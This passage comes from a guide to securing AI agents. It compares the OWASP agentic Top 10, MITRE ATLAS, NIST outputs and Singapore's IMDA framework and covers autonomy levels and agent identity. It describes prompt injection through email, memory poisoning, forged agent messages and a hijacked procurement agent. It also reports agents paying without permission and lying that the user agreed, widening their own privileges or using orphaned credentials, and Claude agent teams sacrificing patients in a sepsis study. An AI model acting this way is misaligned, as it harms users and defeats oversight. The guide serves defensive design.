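| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is malicious or compromised | A fare-comparison add-on copies card numbers |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary text leads the agent to run harmful code | It writes a script to compare fares and includes a command from a web page |
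| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False stored information affects later behaviour | A planted note names a fraudulent agency as the user's favourite |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | A fake message from a budgeting agent approves an expensive fare |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected steps | A wrong date leads to a wrong flight, hotel and car |
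| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | A polished summary hides that the ticket is for the wrong city |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its task or instructions and may conceal it | It pays without permission and reports that the user agreed |

A single attack can involve several of these risks, so the team does not have to assign it to one category. For example, an email that hijacks the assistant's goal might lead the assistant to misuse the payment tool with a card token whose limit is too high. The team can also rule out risks that do not apply, such as ASI07 if the assistant never communicates with other agents.

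TechRepublic described the list as built from real incidents rather than theory. OWASP's launch post supports this for six of the ten risks by naming a case for each, such as an exploit involving GitHub and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The post describes the other four risks, which are identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust, without naming an incident. It also does not estimate how often any of the ten occurs, so a team has to set its own priorities.

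The post also announced an "Adoption Challenge" that offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice. The certification is OWASP's own, not an ISO certificate. OWASP's other documents on agents include a longer threat taxonomy, a guide to threat modelling and code samples. IMDA refers readers to the taxonomy for fuller coverage of threats.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists techniques for attacking AI systems and arranges them by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. OWASP's list can alert a team that someone could poison the travel assistant's memory, while ATLAS helps the team trace the attacker's route, from learning that the assistant reads incoming mail to planting the text and extracting the passport details. ATLAS is of little help with accidental errors such as a wrong date.

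### What NIST has finished, drafted and announced

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols for agents, and researching agent security and identity. The aims are partly commercial. NIST wants companies to adopt agents with confidence and agents and services from different suppliers to work together, and it hopes to cement US dominance in the technology.

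The announcement promised guidelines and other deliverables but did not name them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme's web page as of February, listed two consultations and a series of listening sessions. Neither page mentions an interoperability profile for agents, so teams should not plan around one until NIST publishes it.

NIST is also preparing the control overlays that its draft Cyber AI Profile mentions. They build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a particular technology and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, if a control requires an organisation to review access rights but lets it choose how often, an overlay for agents could set the interval and specify that the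 review covers every tool the agent can call. An organisation that audits its systems against SP 800-53 could then check its agents in the same way.

NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together, but has not published a draft of either. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that reviews job applications. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent overlays as proposed. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS that day to follow the executive order on "super intelligence".

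NIST's taxonomy of attacks is further along. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to reduce the damage. NIST (2026) announced the draft on 9 November, explaining that this edition focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for them. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, so it contains no requirements that a team could build to. Its readers include designers, developers, and people who evaluate and govern AI systems.

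NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST also consulted on a concept paper about identity in the spring and has since started a series of blog posts on the subject. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is the second post.

| NIST output | Status in early December 2026 |
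|---|---|
| Incident practices | Published as version 1.0 in October 2026 |
| Taxonomy of attacks | First public draft, open for comments until 18 December |
| Agent identity | Concept paper and blog posts |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Annotated outline |
| Overlays for single agents and multiple agents | Proposed, with no published draft |
| Standards and protocols from the initiative | Announced in general terms |

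A team designing an agent now can use the incident practices and borrow terms from the draft taxonomy, though some terms may change. It should not wait for the overlays, because NIST's project page gives no publication date for them.

### Where the documents agree and differ

The joint guidance and IMDA give much the same engineering advice. Both call for the least access a task needs, a distinct identity for each agent, human approval before high-impact actions, gradual release and thorough logs. OWASP's principle of least agency is consistent with this advice.

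The agreement is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the groups had worked independently, because documents that share people and sources can overlook the same risks. Both government documents refer readers to OWASP's material. According to OWASP's launch post, national cybersecurity agencies reviewed the Top 10, and its expert review board included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the first author of the new draft taxonomy.

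The clearest disagreement is over sensitive work. IMDA includes a case study of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. The agent calculates salaries, checks expense claims and pays employees. Secure hardware keeps salary figures and bank details out of the model's context and blocks any action outside the limits that the human resources director sets for each pay cycle. The joint guidance would rule this agent out because payroll is sensitive and not low-risk, while IMDA presents it as an example of good controls.

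IMDA advises against running the OpenClaw assistant as supplied in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. IMDA therefore gives heavy weight to the controls around an agent when judging whether it is suitable for such work, whereas the six agencies look mainly at the task.

The agencies' rule is easier to apply and protects organisations that overestimate their own controls, but it does not take good engineering into account. If the payroll hardware works as the company describes, a hijacked model could not reveal a salary it never received or exceed the payment ceiling. But judging whether such a design works takes expertise, so a team without security specialists would be wise to follow the agencies' rule first.

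The documents also differ in the harms they cover. The joint guidance is mainly about security and mentions bias only briefly. IMDA treats unfair actions as one of its main types of risk, with examples from procurement, grants and hiring. An agent could resist every attack and still consistently reject suitable applicants. NIST's planned overlays would not address this risk, since they concentrate on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

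Both government documents suggest additional agents as a safeguard. The joint guidance recommends having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and requiring several agents to agree before moderate-stakes actions. But it also warns that a compromised agent can exploit consensus among the others, and IMDA warns that outcomes become harder to predict as more agents interact. If the checking agents run on the same model and read the same malicious email, their agreement may be little evidence that an action is safe. A payment limit in ordinary code doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so it makes sense to set such limits first and treat checks by other agents as a supplement.

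### Which document to open first

What to read first depends on what the team needs to decide. A small company planning its first agent could read the opening of the joint guidance, then IMDA's tables of risk factors, and go through OWASP's list once it has a rough diagram. An organisation buying a finished agent can skip much of the development material and focus on IMDA's advice about suppliers and the joint guidance's chapters on deployment and operation.

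| Question | Open first | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Should an agent do this task at all? | Joint guidance | Singapore framework, for the factors that raise or lower the risk |
| What could go wrong with this design? | OWASP Top 10 | OWASP's longer threat taxonomy |
| How would an attacker proceed, step by step? | MITRE ATLAS | NIST's draft taxonomy, for attacks on agents |
| Which safeguards should the team build? | Joint guidance, all four stages | Singapore framework, for choosing between code and prompts |
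| Who is responsible, and what should users know? | Singapore framework | Joint guidance, on accountability |
| Could the agent treat people unfairly? | Singapore framework | NIST's AI RMF, for identifying who is affected |
| What if an agent breaks out of a test? | US incident practices | Joint guidance, on isolation and monitoring |

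## Deciding whether to use an agent and how freely it may act

A team that wants to automate a task can build a fixed workflow, a single agent or a group of agents. A fixed workflow can still use a language model for one of its steps, such as extracting the dates from a conference email, but the model does not control which step comes next. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can write the steps down in advance.

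A workflow can handle many business trips. If the dates are always in the calendar, it can read them, search for flights, sort the results by price and show the user three. An agent becomes useful when the next step depends on the result of the last one, for example when the organiser has moved the conference in a later email and the only direct flight is full. IMDA warns that freedom to plan makes an agent less predictable and errors more likely, and suggests holding agents to standard operating procedures in process-driven work. However, a model may not follow a procedure that is only written in its prompt. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend explicit control flows that limit the agent's planning. One way to do this is to put the predictable steps in code and leave the model only those that need judgment.

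### Rating each action before granting it

The advice in the two government documents combines into four steps: listing the agent's possible actions, rating them, removing those the task doesn't need, and setting the autonomy for the rest. Neither document lays out the complete procedure.

The list should include every action the model could take through the harness, not only the steps in the expected plan. For example, a mailbox connection that the team added for searching may also allow sending and deleting. The six agencies rate actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. IMDA's factors help with the rating, although IMDA applies them to a whole use case. Impact is higher when the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, when it can change data as well as read it, and when it works in a field where few errors are acceptable, such as finance. Likelihood rises with the agent's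 autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems, where attackers can plant instructions.

For the travel assistant, the result might look like this:

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of trouble | Reversibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search flights | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | Keep; no approval |
| Read the mailbox | High, because private mail could leak | High, because anyone can write to it | None after a leak | Replace with the calendar, or restrict to certain messages |
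| Hold a seat without paying | Low | Moderate | Full, until the hold expires | Keep; no approval |
| Pay for a ticket | Moderate | Moderate | Depends on the fare | Keep; the user approves |
| Send email | High | Moderate | None | Remove |
| Delete email | Moderate | Low | Partial | Remove |

IMDA treats reversibility as part of impact, while the agencies list it separately. Keeping it separate is more useful here, since a refundable ticket and a non-refundable one can cost the same. Leaving the ratings uncombined also makes sense, because if they were multiplied into a single score, a low likelihood could give an irreversible action a low score.

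Removing unneeded actions comes before setting the agent's level of autonomy, because an action the agent can't take needs no approval rule, monitoring or tests. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need web search.

Rating actions one at a time can miss the danger of combining them. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. For example, reading mail and filling in a form on a website may each look harmless, but an agent that can do both can send private mail to a stranger. The team should therefore also look at pairs of actions, especially any that combine access to private data with a way to send data out of the system. Since autonomy is one of IMDA's likelihood factors, a rating made for a closely supervised agent no longer holds once the supervision is relaxed.

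### Why action space and autonomy are separate settings

A screen-operating agent, like those in Singapore's social-assistance test, has an enormous action space because it can do almost anything a person could do on the same computer. But if the user has to approve every click, its autonomy is very low. By contrast, an agent that analyses sales data in a sandbox without network access might write and run its own code for hours without approval. It has a great deal of autonomy, but the worst it can do is probably waste computing time and produce a wrong report.

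A limit on autonomy works only while the person pays attention or the model follows its instructions, whereas a limit on the action space, such as the sandbox, holds even when nobody is watching. By the fortieth click, the user of the screen-operating agent may be approving actions without reading them, which gives the agent nearly full autonomy over everything on the computer. It is therefore safer to settle the action space first and to rely on close supervision only for risky actions that the task needs.

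### Four levels of autonomy

IMDA sorts agents by how much a person is involved, using a scale adapted from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The last column below gives the engineering each level seems to require.

| Level | What the person does | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step | A clear display of each proposal; often only read access for the agent |
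| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can step in at any time | A harness that can hold a tool call, save its state and resume after the person changes the plan |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Thresholds in code and a dependable way to detect failures |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions later | Complete logs, alerts, a stop function and actions that someone can undo |

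The middle levels differ less than their names suggest, since both require approval for some steps and not others. In practice, they differ because an agent at the third level runs unattended between approvals, so software has to recognise which steps are critical. That is easy for a payment above 500 euros but hard for "an unusual itinerary". A team that expects to move up the scale should build in the ability to hold and resume tool calls from the start, because a harness that runs every call immediately is difficult to convert.

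A single agent can also operate at several levels of autonomy. The travel assistant might search on its own, ask before paying and leave visa applications entirely to the user. Assigning a level to each action avoids an argument about how autonomous the assistant is overall.

### When to widen or narrow autonomy

Graduated autonomy means giving an agent little freedom at first and more as evidence accumulates. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back an agent's scope. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, a short list of trusted tools, and low-risk internal systems, then expanding to all users, more tools, and other systems. Neither document specifies how much evidence is enough.

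If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Thirty bookings without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones, but an attacker will look for cases that don't. A clean record is evidence about ordinary mistakes, so a team needs separate attack tests before it exposes the agent to more outside content.

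Supervised use can supply much of this evidence. While the user still approves each payment, the harness can record how often the user accepts the proposal unchanged. This record approximates what would happen without approval, provided that users check each proposal. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well, which would make the agent look more reliable than it is. The agencies also advise testing at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and models, so a good result in one configuration should not automatically justify using another.

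Narrowing an agent's permissions should take much less evidence than widening them. One attempt to reach a system outside its task is enough to pause an agent, even if the cause turns out to be harmless. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict permissions when unexpected behaviour appears, and a way to return to a version that worked. Giving an agent a new model or tool is also a good reason to reduce its autonomy by one level, because its record was built with a different system. These steps are much easier if permissions and approval thresholds are settings an operator can change without rewriting the agent.

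Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework describes two deployments that apply these ideas. In one, GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding assistants in phases, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. In the first phase, only GovTech staff could use the assistants, and only on low-risk systems and without external MCP tools. The agency used this period to build central logging and a safe way to connect approved tools, and to test its guardrails against attacks. It also reduced the mental load on the people approving actions, a problem that might have been harder to fix after a government-wide launch.

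The automation company Dayos built an agent for its internal IT requests and sorted the requests into tiers by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight. Dayos (2026) puts 60% of requests in the lowest tier, which includes password resets and status enquiries. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it before it takes effect. The agent may not act on the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

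Rajah & Tann describe the lowest tier as fully automated with biweekly audits, while Dayos says the agent proposes an action and someone confirms it. Those are different levels on IMDA's scale. The tier also includes access requests, which are hard to distinguish from the permission changes in the top tier, and even a password reset is serious if the person asking is an impostor. Dayos says the agent let it retire its old ticketing system in 45 days and save $121,000 a year in licences, but it gives no error rate. The case shows that a company can run such tiers, but the difficulty is in deciding which requests belong in each one.

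### Splitting the work among several agents

IMDA notes that several agents can sometimes do better than one because each can specialise and they can work in parallel. They may work in sequence, under a supervising agent, or as a "swarm" whose members hand work to each other as needed.

Security is another reason to split the work. The joint guidance recommends separate roles, such as orchestrator, reader and actuator, but does not define them. In the travel assistant, the orchestrator would plan the trip and assign the work, the reader would open the mail but have no power to act, and the actuator would hold the card but have no access to the mail. A malicious email could then hijack the reader without directly reaching the payment tool. The benefit depends on what the reader may pass on. If it may pass on only a city and two dates, an attacker can do little more than send the user to the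 wrong place, but if it may pass on free text, that text can include the attacker's instructions.

Splitting also creates more places for a cascading failure to spread. If the reader takes the conference dates from last year's invitation, the orchestrator plans around those dates, and the actuator checks the flight against the plan and pays. Each later check passes because it compares the work with the previous agent's output, not the original email. The agencies advise confirming critical details against several sources, which here could mean checking the dates on the conference website before payment. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually, including what happens to the others when one is compromised.

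### Do teams behave as safely as single agents?

Two 2026 papers, both supported by the Anthropic Fellows Program, compare teams of agents with single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to one coding agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. They repeated the comparison with five Claude models, running each set-up about 30 times.

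In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this scenario if missed. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even with no false alarms. The experiment measured which requirement the agents sacrificed, since they could not meet both.

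Teams tended to sacrifice patients' welfare. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, where a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. How a model performs alone, or in a team on a different task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

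Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder looked after its own module, so teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across the models, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4 after adjusting for those three behaviours. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

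Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including giving the agents a group chat and having them review each other's code, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification and one coder acted as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. This still left an 8-point gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

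This complicates the advice to separate roles. Narrow roles limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they also encourage each agent to leave the overall result to others. The safety lead fixes that by having the broad access that least privilege is meant to prevent. A lead that can read everything and halt the work, but not edit it, might be a reasonable compromise, though the study did not test one. On the sepsis task, requiring coders to escalate concerns to the manager did not close the gap.

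The results come only from Claude models and from tasks with a built-in conflict between safety and cost. Nine agents are a lot for a small program, and a team with a more natural division of labour might do better. Further tests on consulting proposals showed a clear gap for Opus 4.1 and smaller or less consistent gaps for newer models.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for scarce resources. It compared one coordinator serving all users with a team with one agent per user, across 77 scenarios. The scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. The table gives results for teams whose agents could communicate, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

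| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Larger groups did worse in the budget setting, where the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four agents to sixteen.

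Bookings often failed because the agent that completed the order had not read a request sent to it. The request had been sent to that agent in 94–99% of cases, but was in its context at checkout in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this rescued 73% of them, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent check out rescued 47%, barely more than the plain rerun. In the budget setting, by contrast, a lead instructed to rank jobs by value helped groups of four and eight outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, better booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team to 95%.

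Teams of agents therefore need not do worse, but the remedy depends on the type of failure, which a designer may not know in advance. The scenarios also deliberately created scarcity, so they do not show how often such conflicts arise in practice. A coordinator has drawbacks too. It sees every user's data, so a single hijacking exposes all of them, and it may be impossible to use one when the users belong to different organisations. For four colleagues on the same trip, one assistant is probably better. Where several agents are needed, someone should be responsible for the overall result, and the harness should enforce the important handoffs.

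### Should agents do only low-risk work?

Many organisations use agents well beyond the six agencies' limit of low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Besides the payroll agent, the Singapore cases include an agent at the software company Workday that helps screen job candidates. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would write more than 20% of public commits (saved code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026.

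Wide use is weak evidence of safety, since companies rarely publish how often their agents fail. The agencies urge caution mainly because current tests cannot reliably validate agents, and this applies just as much to agents already in service. The unpredictable differences between teams of agents and single agents support this concern. But an organisation that has already given an agent consequential work needs to know how to limit the damage, and a rule against starting doesn't help it much.

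The joint guidance is not entirely consistent either. Its introduction says to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks, but its conclusion recommends deploying them incrementally, "beginning with" such tasks. The conclusion fits better with the advice on graduated autonomy, since that advice would have little purpose if agents could never take on riskier tasks.

One workable interpretation applies the limit to individual actions instead of whole jobs. An agent can help with IT support without changing permissions, and a recruitment agent can schedule interviews without ranking the candidates. Agents can then assist with consequential work while people keep the decisions that are hardest to reverse. This approach protects confidentiality less well, because an agent with read-only access to salary records can still leak them if it has any way to send information out. For sensitive data, the agencies'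 stricter rule is the safer default unless the model never receives the data, as in the payroll agent's design.

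## Giving the agent an identity and permissions

An agent can't read a calendar or buy a ticket until a service accepts its credentials, so someone has to decide whose credentials it uses. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. Lax authentication or authorisation is riskier for an agent than for a conventional program that makes the same few calls every day.

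### Three ways to connect the travel assistant

Suppose a company gives the travel assistant to its staff and runs the calendar and the booking service itself. In the quickest design, the assistant logs in as the employee. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes this sharing of personal and work credentials as a common pattern. Running an agent on the employee's laptop under the employee's account is much the same, even if the employee never shared a password.

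When the assistant acts through the employee's account, the booking log records that the employee bought the ticket. If the employee denies it, the company can't tell which of them made the purchase. It lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation, which is proof that a person did something, strong enough that they can't credibly deny it. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can also reach everything the employee can, including systems unrelated to travel. And if the assistant has the password, the company can't reliably shut it out without changing the employee's login too.

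A shared service account belongs to software instead of a person. Every copy of the assistant uses the same account, so the log shows that the assistant made a booking but not for which employee. The assistant often accesses the account with an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, since anyone who has it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who stole the key could access every employee's calendar.

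The shared account is a problem even if nobody steals the key. It needs enough access to serve any user, so an intern could ask the assistant for the chief executive's itinerary. The calendar service would receive only a request from an authorised assistant. The assistant would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

In the third design, the assistant has its own identity and holds delegated authority from each employee it works for. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The assistant's identity alone should give it very little access. To read an employee's calendar, the assistant also needs a grant from that employee, and a call should succeed only if both the assistant and the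 employee have the right to make it.

| Design | What the log shows | What an attacker gains | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The employee did it | Everything the employee can reach | Change the employee's credentials |
| Shared service account | The assistant did it, for an unknown user | The combined access of all users | Replace the key, which stops every copy |
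| Own identity with delegated authority | The assistant did it for this employee, under this grant | What the stolen grant covers, until it expires | Withdraw one grant, or disable one agent |

The last row applies only if the attacker steals one token or hijacks one employee's session. An attacker who takes over the server that stores the grants still gets all of them.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) adds that the identity should be short-lived and bound to claims such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. Services would validate those claims at every critical operation. If someone tampers with the code, the identity no longer matches and the agent loses access. The drawback is that a team has to issue a new identity with every release.

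Delegated authority is not always available. NIST notes that companies have little or no control over the agents consumers bring, and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the consumer has shared a password. The FIDO standards group is looking at credentials for agents that services could tie to a user, but this work is at an early stage. Some jobs, such as a nightly check for cancelled flights, also have no user to delegate authority. A service account is reasonable for these, provided that each job has its own account, which permits nothing beyond that job.

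### One delegated call with OAuth

OAuth is the common standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names it as a way to manage what agents may do. A booking inside the company could work as follows.

The assistant sends the employee's browser to the company's authorisation server, the system that handles logins and issues tokens. The request identifies the assistant and lists the scopes to approve, which are named permissions such as "read calendar" and "create booking". The employee logs in and approves the scopes on the server's own page, so the assistant never receives the password. The server then returns a one-time code. The harness sends this code back with proof of the assistant's identity and receives an access token.

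The access token is typically a signed record of the user, the agent, the permitted scopes, the service that should accept it and the time it expires. The server may also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets the harness obtain new access tokens without asking the employee again. The harness should store both tokens and keep them out of the model's context, because the model doesn't need them and could be tricked into revealing them, for example in an email.

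When the assistant is ready to book, the harness asks the authorisation server to exchange this token for a narrower one to send to the booking service. If the harness forwarded the original, the booking service would hold a token that also gives access to the calendar.

| Contents | First token | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee | The employee |
| Acting for the user | Travel assistant | Travel assistant |
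| Accepted by | The company's travel systems | Booking service only |
| Scope | Read calendar, search flights, create booking | Create booking |
| Expires after | One hour | Five minutes |

The server has to enforce the narrowing by refusing to add any scope that the first token lacks. The same approach helps when one agent passes work to another. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that carries an authorisation's context along a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks at each handoff.

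The booking service then checks the token's signature, expiry, intended recipient and scope. An ordinary bearer token works for whoever presents it, so the service may also require the caller to prove that it holds a matching secret key. An OAuth extension called DPoP does this, so a thief who lacks the key can't use a stolen token. A valid token sets only the upper limit on what the assistant may do, so the service must also apply the company's own rules, such as allowing this employee to book economy fares up to 500 euros. If every check passes, the service makes the booking and logs the employee, the assistant and the grant together.

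If the employee withdraws consent or an administrator disables the assistant, the authorisation server stops issuing and renewing tokens. However, a service that verifies signatures itself will keep accepting an existing token until it expires. The service can instead check each token with the authorisation server, which removes this delay but adds a network request and makes every booking depend on that server. With the five-minute token, the delay is at most five minutes even without the extra request.

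On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines to help organisations protect such tokens from attackers. The guidelines are relevant to agents, though not specific to them, because an agent's harness handles many tokens.

The token exchange protects the employee if the booking service leaks its token, but it does little if an attacker hijacks the assistant itself. The harness still holds the first token and can exchange it for any permission that token covers. The possible damage then depends on how broad the original consent was and on the rules on the server and the services.

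### Why permission needs a check at every call

A harness could check the employee's rights once, when the assistant starts, and reuse the result all day. In the six agencies' customer-support scenario, the attacker uses such a stale "allow" decision to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

Rights also change for ordinary reasons. If an employee moves from finance to sales at noon, both the employee and the assistant should lose access to the finance calendar immediately. Many of the details needed for a sensible decision, such as the amount of a payment or the name of the payee, don't exist at start-up. A check in the morning can establish that the assistant may make payments, but the system must check at the moment of payment whether the assistant may send 480 euros to this airline for this employee.

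Permissions that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information in combination, and agents make this problem worse. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether the user has a right to see the combined answer. For example, several managers' trips to the same small town may each look routine, but together they could reveal a planned takeover. Checking each calendar entry separately would not detect this, and the concept paper does not offer a solution.

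The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, which is a service that approves or denies each request. They also recommend issuing credentials just in time for high-impact actions. A central service lets an administrator change a rule once for all agents, but everything else then depends on it, so the team should decide early what happens when it is down. For payments, the safe choice is to block them all until it is back.

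Checking permissions at every call still misses some unwanted actions. If a planted email causes the assistant to book a hotel the employee didn't want, and the employee is entitled to book hotels, every check passes because the checks test only permission and can't detect what the employee intended.

These limits fail if the agent can edit its own permissions, because an attacker who hijacks it needs only one successful instruction to widen its access and bypass them. The agencies want developers to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. They also want every delegation to another agent to have approval, or at least an explicit expiry and a recorded chain of grants. An agent can also widen its access without an attacker. NIST warns that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may exploit vulnerabilities or use orphaned credentials (ones that nobody manages any longer)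 to gain more access.

An agent can change its own privileges even if it has no tool made for that purpose. A coding agent might be able to edit the file that contains its limits, or deploy a new version of the policy service. An office agent might add itself to a staff group with wider access, or start a second agent with a more powerful account. Designers should trace where each limit is stored and who can write there. An agent may request more access, as long as the decision lies with a person or a separate system whose credentials the agent does not hold.

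### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The procurement agent in the agencies' scenario manages purchase approvals and supplier correspondence on its own. It has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation reviewed that access only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one that nobody had considered risky.

The tool has little power of its own, but it gives the attacker the agent's power. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not. No alert goes off, and the legitimate-looking audit log delays detection.

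The agencies blame excessive privileges, implicit trust and weak identity controls. All three are worth fixing, but some fixes would have limited the attacker more than others. Narrower access would have stopped the attacker from changing contracts, for example, if the agent only needed to read them. But the agent would still have had permission to approve payments, because that is its job. Checking permissions again at each call would not have helped either if the finance system checked only whether the procurement agent was allowed to approve payments.

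Delegated authority would have stopped the attack as described. In that design, each approval must carry both the agent's identity and a grant from a budget holder with the authority to spend the money, and the finance system checks that person's rights. The compromised tool has no such grant, so its payment request fails however well the attacker worded it. Unlike Hardy's compiler, the agent keeps its own authority separate from the budget holder's all the way to the finance system.

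A more patient attacker could wait until a real buyer starts a purchase and then replace the supplier's bank account number with another. The buyer's grant would still be genuine. To stop this, the grant has to specify the payment it allows, for instance up to 12,000 euros to this supplier's registered account for this order. The changed account number would then not match the grant.

This remedy also conflicts with the organisation's wish for the agent to work autonomously, because the agent saves much less work if a person has to issue a grant for every purchase. A standing grant is a reasonable compromise. A budget holder could authorise purchases below 2,000 euros from existing suppliers for three months, up to a monthly total, and approve anything else individually. An attacker could still misuse the standing grant, but could take no more than the budget holder's limits allow.

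### What NIST has published on agent identity

Booth and colleagues released their concept paper as a draft on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. It comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products and documents how it built them. The paper proposes a project of this kind for agents that would end with a practical guide.

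The project would cover telling agents apart from people, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate authority to them, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. The paper lists existing standards the project might use, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs their own cryptographic identities. For now, the scope is limited to agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which leaves delegation between organisations unresolved.

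Much of the paper consists of questions, including some that designers most want answered. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, whether an agent's identity should last for one task or persist, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. A team can use these questions to review its own design, but it will have to answer them itself.

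The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes it as "potential". The centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis.

Booth and three co-authors published the design tenets on 27 October 2026, after the first post in the series had promised principles for durable agent design. The tenets appear in a blog post, so they impose no requirements, and an auditor can't certify an agent against them.

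A team doesn't have to wait for the guide. NIST says organisations can already issue credentials that are dynamic, tightly scoped and restricted to one recipient, even though the standards still need to evolve for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on identity systems, is more cautious in its reply to NIST, describing a mismatch between the detailed access control that users and agents expect and what organisations have put in place. They can both be right, because the specifications exist, but a company whose booking system accepts only an API key can't use them until someone replaces or wraps that system.

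### Where delegation breaks down

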